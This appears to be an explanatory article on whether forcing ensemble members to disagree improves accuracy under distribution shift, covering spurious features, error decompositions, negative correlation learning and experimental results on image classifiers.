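# Diversity versus accuracy in model ensembles under distribution shift

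## What is ensemble diversity, and why force models to differ?

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, called its members, into one, usually by averaging. This helps only where the members make different mistakes. Ensemble diversity is the general term for how much they differ. Some researchers leave diversity to chance, while others add a term to the training objective that penalises similarity between members, often in the hope that the ensemble will cope better with data unlike its training data.

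The usual illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most cow photographs in a training set show green pasture, most camel photographs show desert, and a neural network minimises its training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on a cow on a sandy beach. Background colour is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not after the setting changes. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), a network relies on colour because it is an easy signal and using it barely hurts the loss. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) builds the same imbalance into a toy version of the problem, where the background signal is 100 times as large as the animal signal and the background matches the animal in 95 to 99 per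 cent of cases.

The story has some basis in fact. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a test of a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. The tagger labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one photograph of cows on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal. For another, the closest label was "mammal". Three pictures prove little, but the paper also measures error rates at new locations. A classifier for wildlife-camera images from the American Southwest got 19.06 per cent of images wrong at the camera locations in its training data and 41.04 per cent wrong at new locations in the same region, with the same species. Cropping the images to the animal lowered these figures to 8.14 and 19.56 per cent. The error still more than doubled at new locations, so the scenery around the animal was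 not the only cause. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the Southwest images with pictures from the Serengeti to test a wildlife model across regions.

Suppose an engineer trains five copies of the cow-and-camel network, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Researchers call such a group a deep ensemble. If each copy errs on 20 per cent of images and the errors are independent, a majority vote errs on only 5.8 per cent, because at least three copies must fail on the same image. If all five have learned to rely on the background, they fail on the same images, and the vote errs on 20 per cent, the same as a single copy, while using five times the computation.

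Averaging has the same limit. If five members each put the probability that the beach cow is a cow between 0.05 and 0.10, their average also falls in that range. Voting and averaging can give different answers only when members disagree. If two members put the probability at 0.95 and three put it at 0.30, the vote returns "camel", while the average of 0.56 returns "cow".

### Kinds of distribution shift

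Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Test data are in-distribution if they are drawn from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, treats data as a mixture of domains such as hospitals, cameras or countries. The training distribution is $\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$, where $P_d$ is the distribution within domain $d$ and $q_d^{\text{train}}$ is that domain's share of the training distribution. The test distribution mixes domains in different shares, and some of them may be absent from training. Work on ensembles uses roughly four kinds of shift.

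- Corruption degrades the inputs and leaves the labels alone. ImageNet-C takes the validation images of ImageNet, a standard photograph-classification dataset, and pixelates them, blurs them or adds simulated snow.
- Natural resampling means collecting fresh data under other conditions. ObjectNet shows objects from ImageNet classes in varied settings and positions. New camera locations and new hospitals belong here as well, and Koh and colleagues call the task domain generalisation when every test domain is new.
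- Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of groups that the training data already contain. One satellite-image classifier in the benchmark reached 55.3 per cent accuracy on the Americas and 32.8 per cent on Africa, which is why researchers typically judge models here by their worst group.
- Reversal of a spurious correlation puts the cow on the sand. Waterbirds alters the backgrounds behind birds for this purpose, and Colored MNIST changes the colours of handwritten digits.

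Success on one kind of distribution shift need not carry over to another. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand image corruption but not a change of dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. A gain on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that a model will recognize cows on beaches. In an ensemble, noise may scatter the members' errors, so that averaging removes part of them. But when a correlation reverses, every member that relies on the background errs in the same direction.

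### Underspecification and simplicity bias

If every cow in the training set stands on grass, a network that recognises grass and a network that recognises cows fit the data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Those predictors may behave very differently in other domains.

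To show this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary ImageNet images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Two copies chosen at random gave different labels to 16.0 per cent of all ImageNet images, 24.5 per cent of ImageNet images in the classes shared with ObjectNet, and 50.9 per cent of ObjectNet images. Random seeds alone produce diversity, and more of it under shift. They did not produce a robust network, because even a copy two standard deviations above the mean would have labelled only about a quarter of the pixelated images correctly.

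Models can also rely on spurious features for reasons other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues also describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they deemed cancerous. The ink may carry information that the rest of the image lacks. If so, the most accurate in-distribution predictor has to use it, and a member that ignores it loses in-distribution accuracy however well its designer chose the penalty. When the data are merely underspecified, a member can ignore the spurious feature without losing in-distribution accuracy.

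Random variation in training does not sample evenly from the predictors that fit the data, because neural networks tend to rely on the simplest predictive feature and neglect others. This tendency is called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature. In one experiment, they stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph of a car or truck, so that either half predicted the label. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone. Randomising the digits reduced their accuracy to roughly chance, and randomising the photographs did not change it, although a network trained only on the photographs reached 95.4 per cent accuracy.

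Their test of ensembles is directly relevant to the five copies of the cow-and-camel network. On data with one simple but noisy feature and many complex, noiseless ones, each network learned the noisy feature. Ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75 per cent accuracy because their members misclassified the same instances. On other data, where all features were equally simple, different starting weights led networks to learn different features. Single networks scored about 75 per cent, but ensembles of five improved on that by about 15 per cent and ensembles of ten by about 20 per cent.

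These datasets are constructed, and Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features tend to be the simple ones but do not show this for natural images. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the early demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than modern image classifiers.

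Retraining with new seeds produced varied behaviour in the ImageNet experiment but no useful variation in the noisy-feature experiment. The most likely explanation is that the seed affects which cues a network learns only when many are about equally easy to learn. If one cue is far easier than the rest, networks learn it whatever the seed. Grass and sand seem to be such cues, and the argument for forcing ensemble members to differ is strongest in cases like this.

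### Where the difference comes from

*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019) divides training methods into those that promote diversity implicitly, through random changes to the training conditions, and those that promote it explicitly, through the objective function. Random seeds and resampled data are implicit sources. An engineer can also combine different architectures or start members from different pretrained models. These methods don't require a penalty or direct the members towards any particular kind of difference.

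Explicit methods mostly share one form. For members $f_1,\dots,f_M$ with parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$, the training loss is

$$L(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_m(x),y)\big]+\lambda\sum_{m<n}s(f_m,f_n).$$

The left-hand sum adds up each member's ordinary prediction loss $\ell$ on inputs $x$ with labels $y$. The right-hand sum is the diversity penalty, in which $s$ scores how similar two members are. When the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0, the members train as usual, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes them harder to differ. Sign conventions vary. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) use a weight whose negative values encourage diversity.

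The choice of $s$ matters as much as the weight. A penalty on outputs compares the members' predicted probabilities on the same input, for instance through their variance. A penalty on errors also uses the labels, so that members avoid being wrong in the same way; boosting does something similar in sequence, training each new model to specialise in its predecessors' mistakes. Both penalties are usually applied to the training set, but with two classes and one correct label per example, members that give different labels cannot all be right. Ross and colleagues add that diversity on training examples need not carry over to shifted data. They created two-dimensional datasets with gaps, on which two classifiers can agree at every training point and disagree completely in the gaps. Retraining from new starting weights alone gave essentially identical classifiers on these datasets.

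They compare input gradients instead. A model's input gradient measures how its output would change with a small change to each part of the input, and so indicates which features the model uses. Ross and colleagues penalise the squared cosine of the angle between two members' gradients, which is smallest when the gradients are at right angles. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, penalise the dot product, which keeps falling below zero as the gradients turn in opposite directions. They reason that the prediction loss holds every member to the same values at the training points, but different slopes there make the predictions diverge farther from those points.

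Designers can also push models to differ in their internal features (the activations of a hidden layer) or their weights. Weights are the least convincing choice, because swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes the list of weights but leaves the function exactly the same. For this reason, Teney and colleagues reject weight-space penalties, which would not guarantee that the networks learn different functions.

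### From random forests to deep ensembles

The belief that diversity can justify worse individual models comes from decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no splits. Bagging trains each tree on a bootstrap sample, a set drawn at random with replacement from the original data and equal to it in size. Random forests also restrict each split to a random subset of the features. Both methods produce worse individual trees, but Abe and colleagues recount that the added diversity more than compensates, with random forests generally outperforming bagged trees and bagged trees outperforming single ones. Leo Breiman, who introduced both methods, bounded a forest's error by a function of the strength of its trees and the correlation between them, which made trading individual strength for diversity seem justified.

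Deep ensembles do not make this exchange. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend five networks by default, each trained on the full training set with different random starting weights and shuffling, and they average the predicted probabilities. They aimed more for better uncertainty estimates than for higher accuracy. They also tried bagging, which made performance worse. An example enters a bootstrap sample of size $N$ at least once with probability $1-(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches $1-1/e\approx 0.632$ as $N$ grows, so each network trains on only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples. Trees may need that randomness, but a neural network already gets some from its starting weights and typically does better with more data. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) reports a milder result, that adding bagging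 gave no improvement.

Later methods for making deep ensembles more diverse have mostly worked no better on large networks. By 2023, Abe and colleagues had found few that improved more than modestly on plain deep ensembles.

### A better average or a better member

Researchers add penalties that force models to differ for two reasons. Some want members whose errors are less correlated, so that the combined prediction improves. Others want a member that does not rely on the spurious feature, whether or not the combined prediction improves. Teney and colleagues have the second aim, and state that their work "is not about building ensembles". They train a collection of models and then select one for use.

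Success depends on whether the goal is a better average or a robust member. Suppose a penalty makes one of the five networks recognise cows rather than their backgrounds, so it gives the beach cow a probability of 0.95, while the other four still rely on the background and give it 0.10. The average is 0.27, and the ensemble answers "camel". The penalty has produced a robust member without correcting the ensemble's answer on this image. The average can also improve without any member becoming robust, because the members' random errors cancel while all five still rely on the grass.

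To show that a diversity penalty improves an ensemble's averaged prediction, a study has to compare the penalised ensemble with an unpenalised one of the same size on shifted data. To show that the penalty produces a robust member, it has to report that member's own accuracy after the shift and provide a way of finding it. A validation set from the training distribution can't identify the robust member, because a model that relies on the background can score just as well there. Teney and colleagues suggest using a small out-of-distribution validation set or having someone who knows the task inspect the models. They also report the accuracy of the best model in each collection, chosen with hindsight. That figure shows how good a model the penalty has produced, but not whether anyone could have picked it out beforehand.

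## How much accuracy is disagreement worth?

When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its squared error equals the members' mean squared error minus their disagreement, measured as their mean squared distance from the average. Suppose two members predict 8 and 14 when the true value is 10. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10. Their average prediction is 11, which has a squared error of 1, so averaging removes 9 units of error. Each prediction is 3 away from the average, so their mean squared distance from it is also 9.

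Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, proved that these two quantities always match. Write $\bar f$ for the average of the $M$ members and $y$ for the true value. A member's error is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth, $f_i-y=(f_i-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$. Squaring this and taking the mean over members gives two squared terms and a cross term, and the cross term is zero because deviations from an average sum to zero. Rearranged, the result is

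$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M (f_i-y)^2-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M (f_i-\bar f)^2 .$$

Krogh and Vedelsby call the last term the ambiguity. One unit of ambiguity offsets exactly one unit of mean member error, so a change in training improves the ensemble only if it adds more to the ambiguity than to the mean member error. The identity also holds for weighted averages, provided the weights are positive and sum to one.

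The ambiguity is never negative, so the ensemble's error is never greater than the mean error of its members. It can be greater than the error of the best member. If the true value were 8, the first member would have no error and the ensemble would have an error of 9. If the true value were 20, the members' mean error would be 90 and the ensemble's would be 81, so the same ambiguity of 9 would reduce the error by only a tenth.

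The ambiguity does not depend on the true value, so an engineer can measure it on unlabelled inputs, including inputs collected after a distribution shift. It is also a lower limit on the members' mean error, since the ensemble's error cannot be negative. If the members disagree strongly on an input, some of them must be badly wrong there, but they can also agree and all be wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a strongly biased ensemble has low ambiguity, because its members have learned similar functions and agree even outside the training set. An example is five networks that all classify the cow on the beach by the sand.

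They wrote "We want the networks to disagree!", but on the condition that individual errors do not rise. Their own experiment shows why that condition matters. They trained five small networks to approximate a square wave from 200 examples and withheld a different set of examples from each, which makes each network less accurate but increases disagreement among them. Averaged over 12 runs, the ensemble's error was the same with 40 examples withheld as with none. In other set-ups the error sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and they could not say when to expect an improvement.

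### What a lower correlation buys

The ambiguity describes one set of trained models. To measure how correlation affects the ensemble's error, it helps to treat training as random, so that new seeds or a new training sample would produce new predictions. A model's bias is then the error of its average prediction over many retrainings, and its variance is the scatter of its predictions around that average.

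Suppose that $M$ members have no bias, that each has variance $\sigma^2$, and that every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is the sum of $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, divided by $M^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar f)=\frac{M\sigma^2+M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2}=\sigma^2\left(\frac1M+\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)\rho\right).$$

With four members and a correlation of 0.6, this comes to $0.70\sigma^2$. Cutting the correlation to 0.3 lowers it to $0.475\sigma^2$. The ratio is about 1.47, so a diversity penalty that achieves this cut may raise each member's variance by about 47 per cent before the gain is gone. The allowable rise is only 23 per cent with two members and 73 per cent with ten. It approaches 100 per cent as the ensemble grows, because each member's own scatter averages out and only the shared part, $\rho\sigma^2$, is left.

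At the break-even point, ambiguity has risen from $0.30\sigma^2$ to $0.77\sigma^2$. Someone tracking only disagreement would see it more than double, even though the ensemble is no better than before.

The example is generous to the penalty, because it assumes that no member has any bias and that all pairs are equally correlated. Ueda and Nakano published the general formula for squared error in 1996. In the form given by Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, it is

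$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-y)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\bar f]-y\big)^2+\frac1M\,\overline{\operatorname{var}}+\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)\overline{\operatorname{cov}},$$

where the bars mark the average variance of the members and the average covariance of the pairs. The squared term on the right is the bias of the ensemble, and $M$ appears nowhere in it. If all members share a bias, averaging more of them does nothing about it. In the four-member example, the lower correlation saves $0.225\sigma^2$. A penalty that also moved every member's average prediction by $0.47\sigma$ in the same direction would cancel that saving without raising anybody's variance. Reliance on a background that has reversed is a shared error of just this sort.

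The correlation $\rho$ also cannot fall below $-1/(M-1)$, because a variance cannot be negative. This limit is $-0.33$ for four members and $-0.11$ for ten, so errors in a large ensemble can offset one another pair by pair only slightly.

### Cross-entropy and the Jensen gap

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. The same subtraction still works. Abe and colleagues define the Jensen gap as the members' mean loss minus the loss of their averaged prediction:

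$$\text{Jensen gap}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M \ell(f_i,y)-\ell(\bar f,y).$$

For squared error, the gap between the mean member loss and the ensemble's loss is the ambiguity. For any convex loss, Jensen's inequality guarantees that this gap is not negative, and an increase in the gap offsets an equal increase in mean member loss. Abe and colleagues plot the gap against the mean member loss, so that ensembles with the same ensemble loss lie along diagonal lines.

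With cross-entropy, the size of the gap depends on how the engineer combines the members. Suppose one classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, with "camel" as the only alternative. The arithmetic mean is 0.60. The geometric mean, rescaled so that the two classes' probabilities add up to one, is 0.66. Averaging the networks' logits, the raw scores that are converted into probabilities, gives the same result.

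| True class | Combination | Mean member loss | Ensemble loss | Jensen gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Arithmetic mean | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Cow | Geometric mean | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Camel | Arithmetic mean | 1.33 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Camel | Geometric mean | 1.33 | 1.09 | 0.24 |

Like the ambiguity in regression, the geometric gap does not depend on the label, so it is the same whichever animal is in the picture. The arithmetic gap does depend on the label, and here it is nearly three times as large when the ensemble favours the wrong animal. Wood and colleagues prove both facts in general. They do not claim that either method predicts better, and in this example each does better once. Most deep ensembles average probabilities, so their exact gain cannot be calculated from unlabelled data.

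### Bias, variance and diversity

Wood and colleagues carry the decomposition over to repeated training, and to a broad family of losses that includes both squared error and cross-entropy:

$$\text{expected loss}=\text{noise}+\text{average bias}+\text{average variance}-\text{diversity}.$$

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make. Diversity is the expected Jensen gap over retrainings, and it can be estimated without labels. This holds exactly only if the combination method matches the loss, with the arithmetic mean for squared error and the geometric mean for cross-entropy. Unlike Ueda and Nakano's covariance, which can be positive or negative, this diversity term is never negative, so it can only lower the ensemble's expected error.

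Ensemble members with the same architecture and training procedure have the same average prediction over retrainings. Wood and colleagues show that diversity then cannot exceed the average variance, and that pooling does not change the bias. Members with different architectures or training procedures can have biases that partly offset each other, in which case the ensemble has less bias than its members have on average.

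The accuracy gained from disagreement can soon reach its limit. In an experiment on Californian house prices, a single regression tree of limited depth had a mean squared error of 0.47, and 30 bagged trees of that depth had 0.35. Removing the depth limit reduced the ensemble's error to 0.30. About 0.28 of that was bias, so adding any number of trees of the same kind could have reduced the error by only about another 0.02.

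Diversity is subtracted in the formula for expected loss, but Wood and colleagues warn that increasing it reduces the loss only if bias and variance stay fixed, and they seldom do, since all the terms describe the same predictions. Members that scatter more widely around their average usually scatter more widely around the truth as well. Where variance caps diversity, a large rise in diversity requires a rise in variance.

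Their measurements agree. On handwritten digits, they bagged networks with 20 hidden units and varied only the size of the ensemble. Bias and variance stayed constant, and the squared correlation between diversity and the ensemble's improvement over its average member was 0.998. When they instead bagged ten trees and varied the trees' depth, which changes bias, variance and diversity, the squared correlation fell to about 0.59. Ensembles of the 20-unit networks were more diverse than ensembles of 100-unit networks but performed worse.

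An invented cost curve makes the consequence visible. Return to the four unbiased members with a correlation of 0.6, and suppose that lowering the correlation by an amount $d$ multiplies each member's variance by $1+5d^2$. In units of the original variance:

| Correlation | Member error | Ambiguity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
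| 0.3 | 1.45 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 1.08 | 0.72 |

The ensemble performs best when the correlation between its members is about 0.46. Below that, disagreement keeps growing but the ensemble gets worse. At 0.2, its ambiguity has more than tripled, yet it performs worse than it did with no pressure to disagree. If the members lost accuracy faster as their correlation fell, the best correlation would be closer to 0.6. The decompositions give how much lost member accuracy a given amount of disagreement can offset, but how much accuracy the members lose to reach that disagreement depends on the models and the data.

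Members that are weak on their own can still make a good ensemble. *Learning with ensembles* (Sollich and Krogh, 1995) solves an ensemble of linear models exactly and finds that large ensembles do best with members that overfit, because averaging removes the variance that overfitting adds. Similarly, in Wood and colleagues' digit experiments, a random forest did worse than bagging with few trees but overtook it as the number of trees grew. The correlation formula predicts this, at least for squared error, because the ensemble's variance depends mainly on the members' own variance when there are few of them and on their correlation when there are many.

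Regularisation is anything in training that restrains a model's flexibility. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (Reeve and Brown, 2018) describes diversity as an inverse form of regularisation, because a penalty that encourages diversity increases the ensemble's effective capacity. If this also holds for classifiers, the penalty could help inflexible members but may only make flexible ones overfit more. This fits the finding of Abe and colleagues that such penalties help ensembles of small networks and harm ensembles of large ones.

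### Majority votes

A vote gives no such guarantee, because disagreement with the majority can also add to the error. Brown and Kuncheva worked out the rule for two classes in 2010. Code the classes as $-1$ and $+1$, let $y$ be the true class and $v$ the majority's choice, and let $a$ be the share of members that disagree with the majority. On any one input,

$$\text{vote error}=\text{mean member error}-y\,v\,a .$$

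If the majority is right, $yv$ equals $+1$ and dissent lowers the error. Brown and Kuncheva call this good diversity. If the majority is wrong, $yv$ equals $-1$ and the dissenting members are right but outvoted. This is bad diversity, because the vote does worse than its members do on average.

If five members are each wrong on one of five images, the vote's accuracy depends on how their errors overlap. If all five fail on the same image, the vote is wrong on 20 per cent of the images. If two fail on one image, two on another and one on a third, the vote is always right, and all the dissent is good. If three fail on one image and two on another, the vote is again wrong on 20 per cent. The members then disagree with the majority in 16 per cent of cases, but half of this dissent is good and half is bad, so the vote is no more accurate than a single member.

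A diversity penalty that works may at first produce bad diversity after a shift. In the beach cow example, all five members rely on the background and are wrong. If one learns to recognise the animal, the mean member error falls to 80 per cent, but its disagreement with the majority adds back 20 percentage points, so the vote is still wrong. The vote becomes correct only when three members are robust. With averaged probabilities, the first robust member lowers the ensemble's cross-entropy even though the answer stays wrong. In the earlier example, where one robust member raised the average to only 0.27, cross-entropy falls from 2.30 to 1.31.

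Wood and colleagues prove that when the loss counts wrong answers, no method of combining models, including voting, has a gain that can be computed without the labels.

### Negative correlation learning

Liu and Yao's negative correlation learning, from 1999, builds the trade between accuracy and disagreement into training. In the notation of Zou (2025), in *Self-Error Adjustment*, member $i$ minimises

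$$\tfrac12(f_i-y)^2+\lambda\,(f_i-\bar f)\sum_{j\ne i}(f_j-\bar f).$$

The penalty is low when a member deviates from the average in the opposite direction to the others. Since all deviations sum to zero, the sum over the others equals $-(f_i-\bar f)$, and the penalty is just $-(f_i-\bar f)^2$. Liu and Yao's gradient for the member's output is

$$(f_i-y)-\lambda(f_i-\bar f).$$

This treats $\bar f$ as a constant, although $\bar f$ includes $f_i$. Letting $\bar f$ vary multiplies the penalty's part of the gradient by $2(1-1/M)$, which rescales $\lambda$ but doesn't change the direction of that part. *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* (2003) drops an assumption of the original work and shows that the method uses Krogh and Vedelsby's decomposition.

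In the earlier example, the two members predict 8 and 14, and the truth is 10. Training moves each prediction against its gradient. When $\lambda$ is 0, the gradients are $-2$ and $4$, so both predictions move towards 10. When $\lambda$ is 1, both gradients equal 1, so both predictions move down. The one at 14 gets closer to the truth and the one at 8 gets further from it, because the gradients now depend only on the error of the average, which is too high at 11.

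To find where training comes to rest, set the gradient to zero for every member. Averaged over the members, the penalty's part vanishes, which leaves $\bar f=y$. Putting this back into each member's equation gives

$$(1-\lambda)(f_i-y)=0 .$$

For any $\lambda$ below 1, the only solution is $f_i=y$ for every member. At a training point that the members can fit exactly, they therefore end up agreeing with a penalty weight of 0.9, just as they would with no penalty. When $\lambda$ is 1, the equation only requires the members' average to equal $y$. If $y$ is 10, predictions of 9 and 11 satisfy this, and so do predictions of $-90$ and 110.

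A weight $\lambda$ below 1 still changes how training proceeds. Each member's deviation from the average shrinks at a rate proportional to $1-\lambda$, while the error of the average shrinks at the full rate. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, disagreement shrinks a tenth as fast as the ensemble's error, so the networks may still differ at the end simply because training stopped early.

The end point moves only if something prevents an exact fit, such as limited capacity or regularisation. Suppose a regulariser pulls each member towards its own target value with strength $c$. The members' deviations then settle at $c/(1-\lambda+c)$ times the deviations among those targets. With $c=0.1$, that fraction rises from 0.09 without a penalty to 0.17 at $\lambda=0.5$, 0.50 at $\lambda=0.9$ and 1 at $\lambda=1$, so more than half of the increase occurs after $\lambda$ passes 0.9.

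Negative correlation learning is one case of a general recipe, which is to reward the Jensen gap directly. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, write it as

$$\text{mean member loss}-\lambda\,(\text{mean member loss}-\text{ensemble loss})=(1-\lambda)\,\text{mean member loss}+\lambda\,\text{ensemble loss}.$$

When the loss is half the squared error, the gradient of this objective with respect to $f_i$ is Liu and Yao's gradient divided by $M$. The same objective works for cross-entropy. A weight of 0 trains the members independently, and a weight of 1 trains the ensemble as if it were a single model. Training on the ensemble's own loss optimizes the loss that matters in use, but it constrains only the combined prediction. This allows learner collusion, where members shift their outputs in offsetting ways that look like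 diversity.

How far can the weight go? The usual bound comes from Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*:

$$\lambda<\frac{M}{M-1}.$$

The upper bound on the weight $\lambda$ follows from the curvature of a member's own loss, $1-\lambda(1-1/M)$, which must be positive for that loss to have a minimum. The bound is 2 for two members and 1.25 for five. However, this curvature describes one member while the others stay fixed, so the members' predictions can still diverge when they update in turn, even though each loss has a minimum. For example, with two members, a true value of 10 and a weight of 1.5, which is within the bound, if the first member predicts 11, the second minimises its loss at 7. The first then minimises its loss at 19, and the second at $-17$.

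Jeffares and colleagues prove that, for any weight above 1, the combined objective has no lower limit if the loss can grow without limit. This is because the mean member loss then has a negative coefficient, so training can lower the objective by making members worse. Averaging probabilities does not prevent this. One member can give the true class a probability close to zero, which makes its own loss very large, while a second member keeps the average probability well above zero.

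Zou argues for the bound $\lambda<(2M-1)/(2M-2)$, or 1.125 for five members, which is tighter than Brown and colleagues' bound, and reports that the practical limit on four datasets was closer to the tighter one. The derivation assumes that the other members' average error roughly equals the ensemble's. The test also raised $\lambda$ in steps of 0.1, which is more than the gap between the two bounds for ensembles with more than six members. Both bounds are above 1 in any case, and researchers generally search between 0 and 1.

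## Why does pushing strong models apart often make the ensemble worse?

Abe and colleagues measured how much a diversity penalty reduces the accuracy of individual members in 574 ensembles of image classifiers, and how much the added disagreement offsets that loss. The disagreement usually made up for the loss when the networks were small, but the penalty usually made the ensemble worse when they were large, and engineers use large networks far more often.

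Each ensemble had four members with the same architecture, or three on ImageNet. The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18, VGG-11, DenseNet and WideResNet. The other datasets were TinyImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two CIFAR datasets contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Abe and colleagues trained the members together with a loss that rewarded differences between their outputs on the training images, and tried four ways of measuring those differences. Two of them use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart probability distributions are and so compares the probabilities given to the wrong classes as well as the right one.

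| What the penalty measures | Small networks: helped | Small networks: hurt | Large networks: helped | Large networks: hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the true-class probability | 20 of 20 | 0 | 5 of 35 | 25 |
| Jensen gap | 17 of 23 | 0 | 3 of 34 | 23 |
| Divergence of each member from the average of the rest | 10 of 23 | 11 | 1 of 31 | 18 |
| Divergence among all members at once | 16 of 20 | 1 | 7 of 34 | 17 |

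Encouraging diversity helped 73 per cent of 86 small-network ensembles and hurt 61 per cent of 134 large-network ones. Another 29 per cent of the large-network ensembles showed no clear change. The totals differ slightly between the published tables (one lists 66 of 85 small-network ensembles as improving), but not by enough to matter.

An ensemble counts as helped or hurt if its accuracy falls more than two standard errors above or below the accuracy of ordinary ensembles. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ensembles of four came from a pool of only five networks, so any two shared at least three members. The two-standard-error band is therefore probably too narrow, and some of the classifications may be noise. But noise should produce both classifications about equally often, and among large networks harm was at least five times as common as help.

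The counts also treat every penalty weight alike, whereas an engineer would try several and keep the best. The 61 per cent therefore shows how often a weight from the tested range did harm, but doesn't show that a well-chosen weight would. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18s reached 71.49 per cent accuracy without a penalty, 71.10 per cent with a penalty weight of 0.5 and 70.16 per cent with 0.9. Abe and colleagues lacked the resources for the repeated runs needed to put error bars on these figures, but no tested weight beat ordinary training.

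The penalties did make the ensembles more diverse, as their Jensen gap on test images was larger and grew with the penalty weight. But in the large networks, the members' own losses grew faster than the gap.

Abe and colleagues also reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded similarity. Of 82 small-network ensembles, 56 per cent did worse than ordinary ones, while 74 per cent of 149 large-network ensembles did as well or better. Among the ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10, the one with the lowest test loss was trained with the reversed penalty. Abe and colleagues suggest that larger networks vary less from one training run to the next, and that discouraging diversity may imitate the effect of using a larger network, but they did not test this hypothesis.

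The diversity penalties that lowered accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images also lowered it on CIFAR10.1, a test set of newly collected photographs for models trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR10.1 is a mild shift produced by natural resampling. It does not reverse a spurious correlation, so these results cannot show how a penalty would affect accuracy on images that do, such as a cow on a beach.

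The Jensen-gap penalty seems to shift gradually from helping to hurting as networks get larger. Abe and colleagues trained plain networks of four sizes with the penalty on a dataset of forest measurements. The smallest, with two layers of 32 units, improved at every positive penalty weight, and the largest, with eight layers of 1,024 units, got worse at every one. Networks with eight layers of 512 units improved at moderate weights and fell below the baseline at higher ones.

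### Confident members have nowhere to go

Suppose four classifiers each give a photograph's true class a probability of 0.99. None of these probabilities can rise by more than 0.01. To make the classifiers differ noticeably, training has to lower at least one of the probabilities, and no other can rise enough to make up for the drop.

The possible predictions for three classes form a triangle, with each corner representing certainty in one class. With more classes, the shape is called a probability simplex. When members are confident and correct, their predictions are all in the same corner, and moving any prediction out of that corner lowers the probability assigned to the correct class. Predictions from unsure members are nearer the middle, where they can move in opposite directions without changing their average.

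| Members' probabilities for the true class | Mean member loss | Jensen gap | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.90, 0.50, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.69 |

Averaging recovers only 0.04 of the 0.17 that the members lose in the confident ensemble, but it recovers everything they lose in the unsure ensemble. If the member that moved away had also corrected a mistake, the ensemble would have gained.

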